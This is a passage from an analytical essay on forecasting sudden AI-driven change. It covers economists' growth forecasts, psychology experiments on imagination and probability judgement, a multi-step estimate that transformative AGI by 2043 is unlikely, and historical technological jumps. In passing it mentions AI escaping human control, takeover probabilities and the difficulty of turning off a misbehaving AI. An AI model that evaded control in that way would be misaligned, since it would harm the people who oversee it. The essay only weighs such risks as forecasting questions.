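The forecasts may be modest because respondents accepted the rapid scenario and then described an economy much like today's. The scenario's text gives some reason to suspect this. If research that took years takes months, it goes roughly twelve times as fast, and the two decades from 2030 to 2050 would contain more than two centuries of research at the old pace. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from extra labour or equipment, is the economic measure closest to technical progress. Yet economists expect it to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, a little over twice the 1.1% they expect if it is slow.

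The economists' forecasts for office work are even harder to reconcile with the scenario. Business and analytical jobs made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, and economists expect about 20% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Because the labour force would shrink, the share of all adults in these jobs would fall from about 13% to 11%. Yet by 2030 AI in this scenario can do the work of any paralegal, clerk or freelance programmer as cheaply and reliably as they can. The economists expect a much sharper fall in manual and industrial jobs, from about 13% of the labour force to 8%, while care and service work grows to 57%. New office jobs might appear, and the law might require a human signature on many decisions, but those effects would have to be very strong to keep the share of office jobs almost constant for twenty years.

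Economists also forecast which occupations would grow between 2025 and 2030, and the rapid scenario hardly changed their answers. The small number of responses could hide some real differences, and five years is a short time for employment to respond. But the scenario describes an enormous change in what machines can do, and one would expect that to affect at least the order of the occupations.

The survey's design may have encouraged cautious forecasts. Respondents saw charts of historical data beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have tied the forecasts too closely to the past. Superforecasters cited historical growth trends as their main reason more often than any other group. Some respondents also seem to have changed the premise. Those who departed from the scenario's text most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics,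 although the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any factory. Anyone who leaves out those robots has good reason to expect less growth, but is then forecasting a different scenario.

Inconsistent answers are a more direct sign that some people didn't carry the scenario into their overall view. A person who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks it could produce anything from stagnation to a boom, must allow for those outcomes in their overall forecast too. For growth in 2025–29, 38% of the public gave an overall range too narrow to fit with what they had said about the rapid scenario, as did 22% of AI experts and only 7% of economists. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves that the researchers fitted to people's answers. Even so, the low figure for economists suggests that they weren't careless with probabilities, though they could have underrated the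 scenario and still given consistent answers.

### Why 3.5% might be a reasonable answer

The other explanation is that respondents took the scenario seriously but expected the economy to be slow to use the new machines, as many of them wrote. The economists' most common argument was that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. Some pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote about the period to 2030. Others mentioned trade wars, lower immigration and an ageing population.

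The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. This argument is weaker than the others. The lack of precedent shows only that the scenario is new, since no developed economy has had machines that do most human work.

The argument from slow adoption, like Max More's argument about slow-moving institutions, is stronger for the first years after the change than for 2050, when AI and robots could be doing much of the installing. But much of the delay could come from customers, courts and voters who want humans in charge, and better machines wouldn't necessarily make them accept AI sooner.

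Bottlenecks could restrain growth even after adoption, as in the weak-links models, and GDP statistics add to the effect by weighting each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose legal services make up 2% of spending, and AI then makes them so cheap that their share falls to 0.2%. Doubling the amount of legal advice would then add only about 0.2% to measured GDP, however useful the advice was. An economy could therefore change a great deal while GDP grew at a familiar rate, because spending would move towards whatever remained scarce.

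Several respondents had doubts about GDP for other reasons. Some thought it would fall if people left work in large numbers. Some respondents in the top fifth of growth forecasts for 2030 questioned whether economic activity in space would count as American GDP, or whether the United States would still exist. They also tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh the obstacles others listed.

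Some low growth forecasts reflect the possibility of catastrophe. One economist wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it and destroy most of civilisation, which would reduce growth to zero. A respondent who gives some weight to a boom and some to a catastrophe can end up with a central forecast near the historical average. The respondents behind the 3.5% median therefore include people who think AI will change little and people who think it could cause either a boom or a catastrophe.

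### What the timing of the forecasts reveals

If slow adoption is the main reason for modest growth, the effect of rapid AI progress should be small at first and much larger after fifteen or twenty years. Comparing the survey's two dates gives a rough check of this. The table shows how much higher each group's median growth forecast is in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
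|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| AI experts | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Superforecasters | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
| General public | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

The AI experts' forecasts fit the argument about adoption, since the effect they expect nearly doubles. The economists expect an effect that barely grows and is already large before 2030, when the most advanced systems would have only just arrived. This is odd for people who think new technology takes decades to affect productivity.

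The economists' pattern could still make sense. Companies would spend heavily on data centres while AI was improving, which would raise GDP at once. The gains from adoption might then come mainly in the 2030s and be over by 2045. Some respondents compared AI to the computer boom of the late 1990s, which raised productivity growth temporarily. The survey has no question about the 2030s, so a boom in that decade wouldn't appear in the answers. On balance, the timing suggests that slow adoption doesn't fully explain the economists' forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

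### Stories and numbers at Threshold 2030

The form of the question may also affect how fully people follow a scenario through to its consequences. In October 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting site Metaculus hosted 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters in Boston for a conference called Threshold 2030. In the most advanced of the conference's three scenarios for 2030, AI outperformed humans at all cognitive work and could replace them in nearly every job. Attendees first wrote about life in each scenario, and for this one they described unemployment of up to 40%, a universal basic income and political programmes written largely by AI. Their later numerical forecasts for 2030 included 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a stable share of income for workers.

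Attendees' numerical forecasts described what they expected to happen, whereas in their essays they assumed the scenario. Someone who thinks such powerful AI is unlikely by 2030 can write about mass unemployment and forecast very little change without being inconsistent.

Karger's economists make a better comparison because they gave numbers while assuming similarly capable AI. Their median forecasts for 2030 in the rapid scenario were 6% unemployment and about 59% participation, which would leave roughly 56% of adults in work. Unemployment of 40% at today's participation rate would leave about 38%. The gap may arise partly because the two groups contained different people and read different scenarios, and because 40% was the high end of what attendees wrote. It may also arise because writing about a world makes people work out its consequences, whereas they can fill in a percentage by starting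 from today's figure.

### What would settle it

A few changes to the survey could show how much each explanation contributes:

- **Hide the historical charts from a random half of respondents.** If their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were much higher, the charts had been holding the others back.
- **Remove the obstacles.** Researchers could tell some respondents to assume that firms adopt the AI within five years and have all the energy and chips they need. People who had reasoned from delays and shortages should then raise their forecasts sharply. If they stayed near 3.5%, delays and shortages were not the real reason.
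- **Ask about the 2030s.** A forecast of very fast growth in that decade would explain why the economists' effect is no larger in the late 2040s.
- **Ask for the steps.** Respondents could estimate how much legal, office and factory work AI does in 2040, and what people then spend their money on. Researchers could calculate the growth that those answers imply and compare it with the growth that the same respondents forecast.
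- **Ask about more than GDP.** If people expected a flood of new medicines and nearly free legal advice alongside 3.5% growth, they would have followed the scenario through and made a point about measurement.

The existing survey has one question of the last kind, about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.7 in 2024, and economists expect it to be 6.5 in 2050 if progress is rapid and 6.7 if it is slow. Such averages have changed little in the past, so this question is less informative about the scenario than one about medicines would be.

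A better survey will help more than waiting for events. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the forecasts with what happens, but nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, and economists give the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. Even if it comes true in 2030, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the late 2040s for almost two decades, and governments will have to decide long before then how much to rely on them.

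## What experiments show about imagining events and judging their probability

Half a century of experiments suggests that people tend to underestimate the probability of events they find hard to imagine and overestimate the probability of events that someone has described vividly. Both tendencies matter when deciding how far to trust these forecasts.

*Visual imagery skills and risk attitude* quotes a 1973 passage in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe how people judge the risk of an adventurous expedition by imagining what could go wrong. If people picture many disasters in detail, the trip can seem extremely dangerous whatever the real odds. They may badly underestimate the risk if some dangers are hard to conceive of or never come to mind.

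An economist who has never pictured a sudden jump in AI capability may underestimate its probability, while someone who has just read *AI 2027* may overestimate the probability of the specific scenario it describes.

### When people struggle to picture an event

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues tested it by describing an invented disease to students. Some students read about familiar symptoms that were easy to imagine, and others about vague or internal symptoms that were hard to imagine. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it was less likely.

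People can treat difficulty imagining an event as evidence that it is unlikely. If this holds for AI, asking forecasters to try harder to picture an economy that doubles every year could make those who fail more confident that it won't happen.

The pattern also appears with real risks. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) asked 840 tourists in Bergen, Norway, about floods, extreme temperatures and three other effects of climate change. The easier tourists found it to imagine an event's consequences, the more probable they thought the event was. The correlation was 0.44, so ease of imagining predicts about a fifth of the variation in judged probability. But the cause could run the other way, since people may hear more about likely events and so find them easier to picture.

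*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments that directly varied how easily mock jurors could imagine a coincidental DNA match. The jurors read about a murder in which the defendant claimed that an incriminating match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Thinking in abstract terms may have a similar effect. *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* reports that people in an abstract frame of mind gave lower probabilities than people in a concrete one, even when an unrelated earlier task had put them in that frame of mind. "Transformative AI" is a very abstract topic, so a question that uses the phrase without examples might get lower answers. None of these studies asked people to forecast technology, though, and jurors and tourists have less practice with probabilities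 than professional forecasters.

### Exponential growth bias

Quantities that grow by a constant percentage are hard to imagine, and people tend to underestimate them. This tendency is called exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. Most estimates were far too low. People did no better when the researchers explained exponential growth, or when they had everyday experience of things that grow this way.

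People who project exponential growth as a straight line can greatly underestimate it. A quantity that doubles every four months grows to 8 times its starting amount in one year and 512 times in three years. Someone who draws a straight line through the first year expects it to gain seven times the starting amount each year, and so predicts only 22 times the starting amount after three years.

| Month | Actual value | Straight line through the first year | Prediction that repeats the previous year's gain |
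|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | |
| 24 | 64 | 15 | 15 |
| 36 | 512 | 22 | 120 |

The last column represents a more attentive person, who updates every year and assumes the coming year will bring the same gain as the last. This person is still wrong by a factor of about 4.3 every year, no matter how long they have been watching. They would be surprised in the same direction each time, as Cotra was when she twice found she had underestimated AI.

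Forecasters can address this part of the problem by plotting growth on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount. Steady doubling then looks like a straight line, which anyone can extend with a ruler. Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding therefore explains why AI surprises the public and politicians better than it explains errors by people who work with METR's charts every week. Even those people still have to work out what a 512-fold increase would mean for a law firm or an army, which the charts don't show.

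People underestimate growth that continues, but this bias is not evidence that a particular curve will keep rising. Someone who expects growth to slow down may have a good reason.

### Aliens that look like animals on Earth

People rely heavily on what they know even when they try to imagine something entirely new. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to imagine and draw animals from another planet. Most of their creatures were symmetrical and had familiar parts such as eyes and legs. Ward called this "structured imagination" because people kept the usual structure of an animal and varied its details.

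His experiment was about what people imagine, not how likely they think it is, but forecasters can't give a sensible probability to an outcome they haven't thought of. If they imagine the world after a jump as today's economy plus very clever software, they will leave out changes to the structure of the economy. That might be why economists in Karger and colleagues' survey predicted that the share of office jobs would stay nearly constant in a world where AI can do most office work.

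Ward's students only had to draw an animal, a simpler task than predicting the smarter mind in Vinge's argument, but they still relied on what was familiar. This isn't always a mistake. Animals that move forward probably benefit from symmetry on any planet, and an economy transformed by AI would still need energy and materials. The students were also under no pressure to be accurate, whereas a team that spends months on a forecast can look for assumptions it has copied from the present.

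### Imagining a victory

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. The students had received no new information about either candidate, so the difference came from imagination alone.

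Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Imagining success seems to have affected their judgement of one memorable event more than their estimate of an ordinary quantity. If the same is true of AI, a vivid story might change someone's probability of a takeover more than their forecast of GDP growth.

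In both experiments, asking students to also explain the event they imagined had no further effect. This is surprising because earlier researchers thought explanations made events seem more likely by supplying causes. Perhaps students who imagined a Carter victory could already think of reasons for it. Readers may need more help thinking of reasons for a takeoff, so an explanation could matter more in that case.

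The effect isn't confined to the students, who had little at stake and perhaps little knowledge. For *Effects of Risk-Focused and Recommendation-Focused Mental Imagery on Occupational Risk Communication*, Welbourne, Hartley and colleagues (2008) recruited 314 farmers at a state fair. The farmers had worked in farming for almost 22 years on average, and all used skid steer loaders, small machines for lifting and carrying that can kill a careless operator. Some read a safety leaflet about accidents that had happened to other farm workers. The rest read about the same accidents in the second person, with instructions to imagine themselves in the driver's seat.

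Welbourne and colleagues predicted that farmers who imagined the accident would feel more at risk, and they report that the imagery influenced how susceptible farmers felt. How easily farmers could picture the accident accounted for part of the effect. The wording affected them despite their long experience with the machines. The change could have made their judgments more accurate, because a farmer who has driven a loader safely for twenty years may underestimate his or her own risk of an accident.

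Imagining an event does not always make it seem riskier. In their main experiment, Bø and Wolff asked some people to imagine personal episodes involving floods or extreme temperatures, and others to think about the same hazards in general terms. The two groups rated the risk about the same, even for floods, which the researchers had chosen because people find their personal consequences harder to imagine. In an earlier experiment on terrorist attacks, they also found no effect.

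One possible reason is that both climate groups had been thinking about the hazard, so the comparison shows only that personal detail added nothing to general reflection. The researchers also measured perceived risk, which combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so their result is weaker evidence about probability alone. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that every vivid account of AI will make its readers believe it.

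### Detail that makes a story more believable

Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, because the story is true only if all its details are. But people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a simple one. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters as well as students. In a study they published in 1983, they asked one group of forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for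 any reason. This is some of the most relevant evidence for AI forecasting, because the participants forecast for a living and the question was about world events.

The two groups' answers can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have given too high a probability because the story was plausible. Those who didn't may have underestimated the chance of a break in relations because they failed to think of any reason for one. Both errors could have occurred, and the same ambiguity arises whenever someone raises their probability of an AI takeoff after reading a scenario.

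A forecaster can check for the conjunction fallacy by estimating the probability of the simpler event first. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 can't consistently give 15% to one that happens by then and starts at an American company after a spy steals its model. If the more detailed scenario seems more likely, the forecaster has to revise one of the two estimates.

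### When the scenarios add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, reports a related problem in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Organisations often use scenario exercises to make experts less attached to a single future. Tetlock had experts work through several detailed scenarios for the same country and give the probability of each. They found each possibility more plausible as they thought about it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

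The experts who were most willing to consider different points of view were especially prone to overestimating the probability of scenarios, since they could imagine how almost any scenario might come about. In Tetlock's other tests, such people were usually the better forecasters.

Suppose an expert reads four scenarios for AI, of which exactly one must happen, and gives them probabilities of 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%. These add up to 130%, so dividing each by 1.3 brings the total to 100% and gives about 31%, 27%, 23% and 19%. The corrected numbers are fair only if thinking about the scenarios inflated all four probabilities by the same proportion. If the expert spent an afternoon on the intelligence explosion and a minute on the slow alternative, the probability of the explosion will still be too high.

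People who read a single scenario never see this warning sign, because no one asks them how likely the alternatives are. A detailed account of a takeoff may raise readers' estimates of how likely a takeoff is mainly because they have never read an equally detailed account of a plateau.

### The arithmetic of a long story

The usual way to correct for the conjunction fallacy is to multiply the probabilities of a story's steps. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Most people would guess much higher because each step seems likely on its own.

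The right number for each step in a story is its probability once all the earlier steps have happened, which can be very different from its probability considered alone. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of about 60%.

Steps can be linked by a shared cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 98% chance of succeeding, and if it is hard, each has a 62% chance. Any single step therefore has an 80% chance overall. The chance that all ten succeed is about 41%, almost four times the 11% that comes from multiplying the ten 80% chances together. Each success is evidence that research is easy, so after nine successes the tenth step has a 97% chance.

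An outcome is also more likely when several routes lead to it. If five independent routes each have an 11% chance of leading to an outcome, the chance that at least one does is about 44%. A scenario's exact story can therefore be very improbable even if something broadly like it is likely, which is how Kokotajlo defends *AI 2027*.

### Ten steps to less than one per cent

The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest on AI run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had a doctorate on semiconductors and had placed highly in several forecasting competitions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and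 that companies have deployed at scale.

They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had come true:

| Condition to meet by 2043 | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI costs less than $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% | 3.8% |
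| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't stop progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't stop progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't stop progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't stop progress | 95% | 0.40% |

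The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that their result surprised them too, and that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. The geometric mean of their ten estimates is 58%, and it would have to be about 79% for the product to reach 10%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised two general objections to their own result, that the method understates how much the steps depend on one another and that it leaves out alternative routes. They answered that their steps were broad enough to cover many routes, and that they had taken dependence into account. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. Accounting for dependence also lowered some of their estimates, because they expected AGI to make war and strict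 regulation more likely.

This is a good answer to the charge that they multiplied ten unrelated numbers. It is less convincing about an intelligence explosion, which would make success more likely at several steps at once. If AI systems did most research, inventing the right algorithms would improve the odds of faster learning, cheaper computing, better robots and more chip factories. If each of those four conditions had a 90% chance once the algorithms existed, and the other estimates stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 15%, which is within the judges' range.

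Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this possibility but doubted it. They thought that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years, because chips were approaching physical limits that AI couldn't remove. So they disagree with people who expect a sudden jump mainly about whether research done by AI would speed up physical technology. The multiplication helps locate this disagreement but can't settle it.

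The estimate of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043 depends on a definition that requires cheap robots that can do most manual work. AI could take over AI research, or change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, without such robots, so the estimate is not the chance of a sudden change from AI by 2043.

### From students to people who forecast AI

Sherman, Carroll and Ward all tested students, and their topics were an invented disease, an election, a football season and imaginary animals. The other studies used mock jurors, farmers and tourists, whose tasks were just as unrelated to AI. These studies show that ease of imagining can change a judgement, but not whether, or by how much, it changes a specialist's forecast of AI.

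Specialists have some advantages in avoiding these mistakes, but their knowledge doesn't fully protect them. They can extend a trend with a formula, check that their probabilities add up to 100%, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who imagined something else, while students in an experiment usually answer once, quickly and alone. Even so, the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied and the political experts Tetlock studied made serious mistakes on questions close to their own work.

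A sudden jump may also be unusually hard for experts to judge. Political experts can compare a scenario with the many governments they have seen fall, but no AI expert has seen an intelligence explosion, so they all have to rely partly on imagination.

### What happens when AI experts read about a jump

Reading a vivid account of a jump changed AI experts' opinions very little in the most direct test. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and then read one of four randomly assigned texts:

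- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future with AGI
- a summary of the dangers of advanced AI by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction, which served as a comparison

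After reading the texts, participants rated the statements again. Their ratings shifted slightly towards concern about catastrophic risks, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing.

Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews and resist changing them. That could be right, but the survey was too small to rule out a moderate effect from the reading. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they split evenly. A comparison of two groups of 22 would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect for a few minutes of reading. Measuring opinions before and after makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still easily miss an effect half that size.

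Some of the experts' comments show why a vivid account may fail to persuade. One complained of "dramatic narrativization" without evidence. Another objected to extending a line on a graph, saying that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which known physics breaks down. Readers like these could imagine where the curve was going but didn't believe it would get there.

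Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Knowing the concept may help people imagine the danger, but worried people are also more likely to study the subject. The survey also did not ask for the probability or speed of a jump, so it cannot show whether the texts changed those estimates.

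### Making a distant risk feel close

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger pair of experiments, reported in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. The system asks about the person's circumstances, writes an opening based on the answers, and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses.

One experiment randomly assigned 1,007 American adults to three groups. The first group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funds for training scientists and doctors. The second read a prewritten story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. The third used the same writing system as the first, but for an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The other experiment used the same design with 894 people, but its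 topic was a cyberattack on satellites.

| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with reading a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for related policies, compared with reading a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for related policies, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

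If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means about 64% of people who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than the average reader of the ready-made story. For an effect of 0.90, the share is about 82%.

The personal stories reliably made a risk feel close, but changed people's policy views much less reliably. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this may be because many people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. People who knew little about science funding also changed their views more than those who knew a lot. That fits the small changes among Field's experts, who presumably already had opinions about AI. Ordinary voters and most politicians may be easier to influence.

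Neither experiment was about AI risk or measured how probable people thought the event was. A person can feel that a satellite attack would affect them personally without thinking it any more likely. The researchers took their measurements right after the writing, so the results don't show how long the feeling lasts.

Some of the change seems to have come from what participants learned, not just from the vividness of the story. Many participants in the satellite experiment wrote that the story had made them notice how much they depended on satellites, for example when they paid by card. They inferred this correctly from facts about their own lives, but only after working through an ordinary day. But the same method could make an invented danger feel just as close, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that people could misuse it this way.

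Specific details had mixed effects. The 14-month wait was among the things participants most often praised, because it helped them picture the consequences, and most often criticised, because they didn't believe it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". AI scenarios with exact dates and approval ratings run the same risk, since a reader who rejects one number may reject the rest of the story.

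## How earlier forecasts of sudden change have fared

People have predicted sudden technological change for over a century, and some of their deadlines have passed, so those forecasts can be checked against events. In 1965 Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge's forecast covers 2005 to 2030, so it could still prove right. It is hard to learn much from individual forecasts like these without knowing how often technology changes suddenly.

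### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts, the think tank whose workshop led to Kokotajlo's first scenario, searched for discontinuities in the history of technology. It asked the public for examples and offered $50 to $500 for strong ones, according to Discover. The researchers gathered data on 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or exponential curve and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

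The size of a technological jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another eleven doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. If researchers instead fit a straight line to the same data, the jump equals about three million years of progress.

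Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | From 13 metres to 62.5 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message from New York to London | From over a week to a few hours |
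| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Faster again, and the cable lasted |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a human-made object | From about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times that of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly double the previous record |
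| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives relative to TNT | From 2 to about 4,500 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York | From 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | From about 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90 |

About a third of the trends had at least one such jump. The average chance of one was 0.1% per trend per year, yet these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the data. A forecaster who always predicts no jump will therefore be right almost every year but still miss a good part of the progress.

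These figures are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for trends that people thought had jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a separate list of 50 technologies. It estimates that about 4 of the 50 would have a large, robust jump, and adds that even this may be too many.

### Where the jumps happened

The jumps clustered in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. When smaller and less certain cases are included, those trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. Broader measures were smoother. American cotton production grew at the same very fast rate before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than ordinary explosives, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. A sudden improvement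 in one technology may therefore not cause a sudden change in the economy.

The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was also only a few years ahead. But an intelligence explosion might first appear as a change in the rate of progress, and sharp changes in rate were more common in the study. Grace counts them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. The brightest artificial light, for instance, went from improving by half a percent a year to an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. Grace says the link between jumps and faster growth is a quick observation that needs checking.

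The *Great Eastern* is a rare case in which a trend like those in explosive growth models has passed the date at which it would have become infinite. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The ship lost money, and by many measures forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Ord's analysis implies that something stopped the curve before it reached infinity. We can't infer from one trend in shipbuilding how far AI would get before something stopped it too.

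Some jumps were predictable from trends that had not yet affected the record. Aircraft got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record for crossing time reflected more than a decade of improvement in speed all at once. The same thing happened with missiles, because a rocket has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Someone could have forecast that jump by following the range and speed of rockets, but not from crossing times alone. Time horizons may similarly help forecast jumps in AI if they measure the ability that matters in real work.

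### Wells, Rutherford and Szilard

The most famous forecast of sudden change from nuclear energy is H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Wells imagined scientists learning to release the energy inside atoms, and a world war in the 1950s in which aircraft destroyed cities with "atomic bombs". He based the idea on the chemist Frederick Soddy's account of radioactivity. Many physicists remained doubtful. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine".

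The physicist Leo Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before. In London, he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech, and it annoyed him. Soon afterwards he realised that if an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could release four more from other atoms, and the reaction would keep growing. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, before he knew which element would work, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered uranium fission, he helped write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. In December 1942 Szilard and Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled chain reaction.

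Wells correctly foresaw that a new source of energy could let one aircraft destroy much of a city, and that governments would get this power before they knew how to control it. He got most of the details wrong. His bombs went on exploding for weeks, airmen dropped them by hand, and factories and vehicles ran on atomic engines before anyone used the bombs in war. The real bomb came from a secret government project about a decade earlier than his, and it did not lead to a world government as the war in his novel did.

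The novel was useful to Szilard even though he couldn't have planned anything from its details. Reading it had made him think about what a chain reaction would mean before he knew how to produce one, so he took the idea seriously and tried to keep it secret. But people remember this case because the forecast came true. In 1901 Wells had also written that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking, yet within fourteen years German submarines were sinking merchant ships in large numbers. A reader couldn't have told from the two books which forecast would prove right.

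Rutherford's mistake is also a poor basis for a general lesson. He had good reasons for doubt, because the methods physicists knew in 1933 used far more energy than they released. Sceptics have also correctly dismissed many inventions that never worked, but nobody collects those cases. To learn whether vivid forecasts or confident doubts are more reliable, one would need a list of both compiled before the results were known.

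### Two readings of the same history

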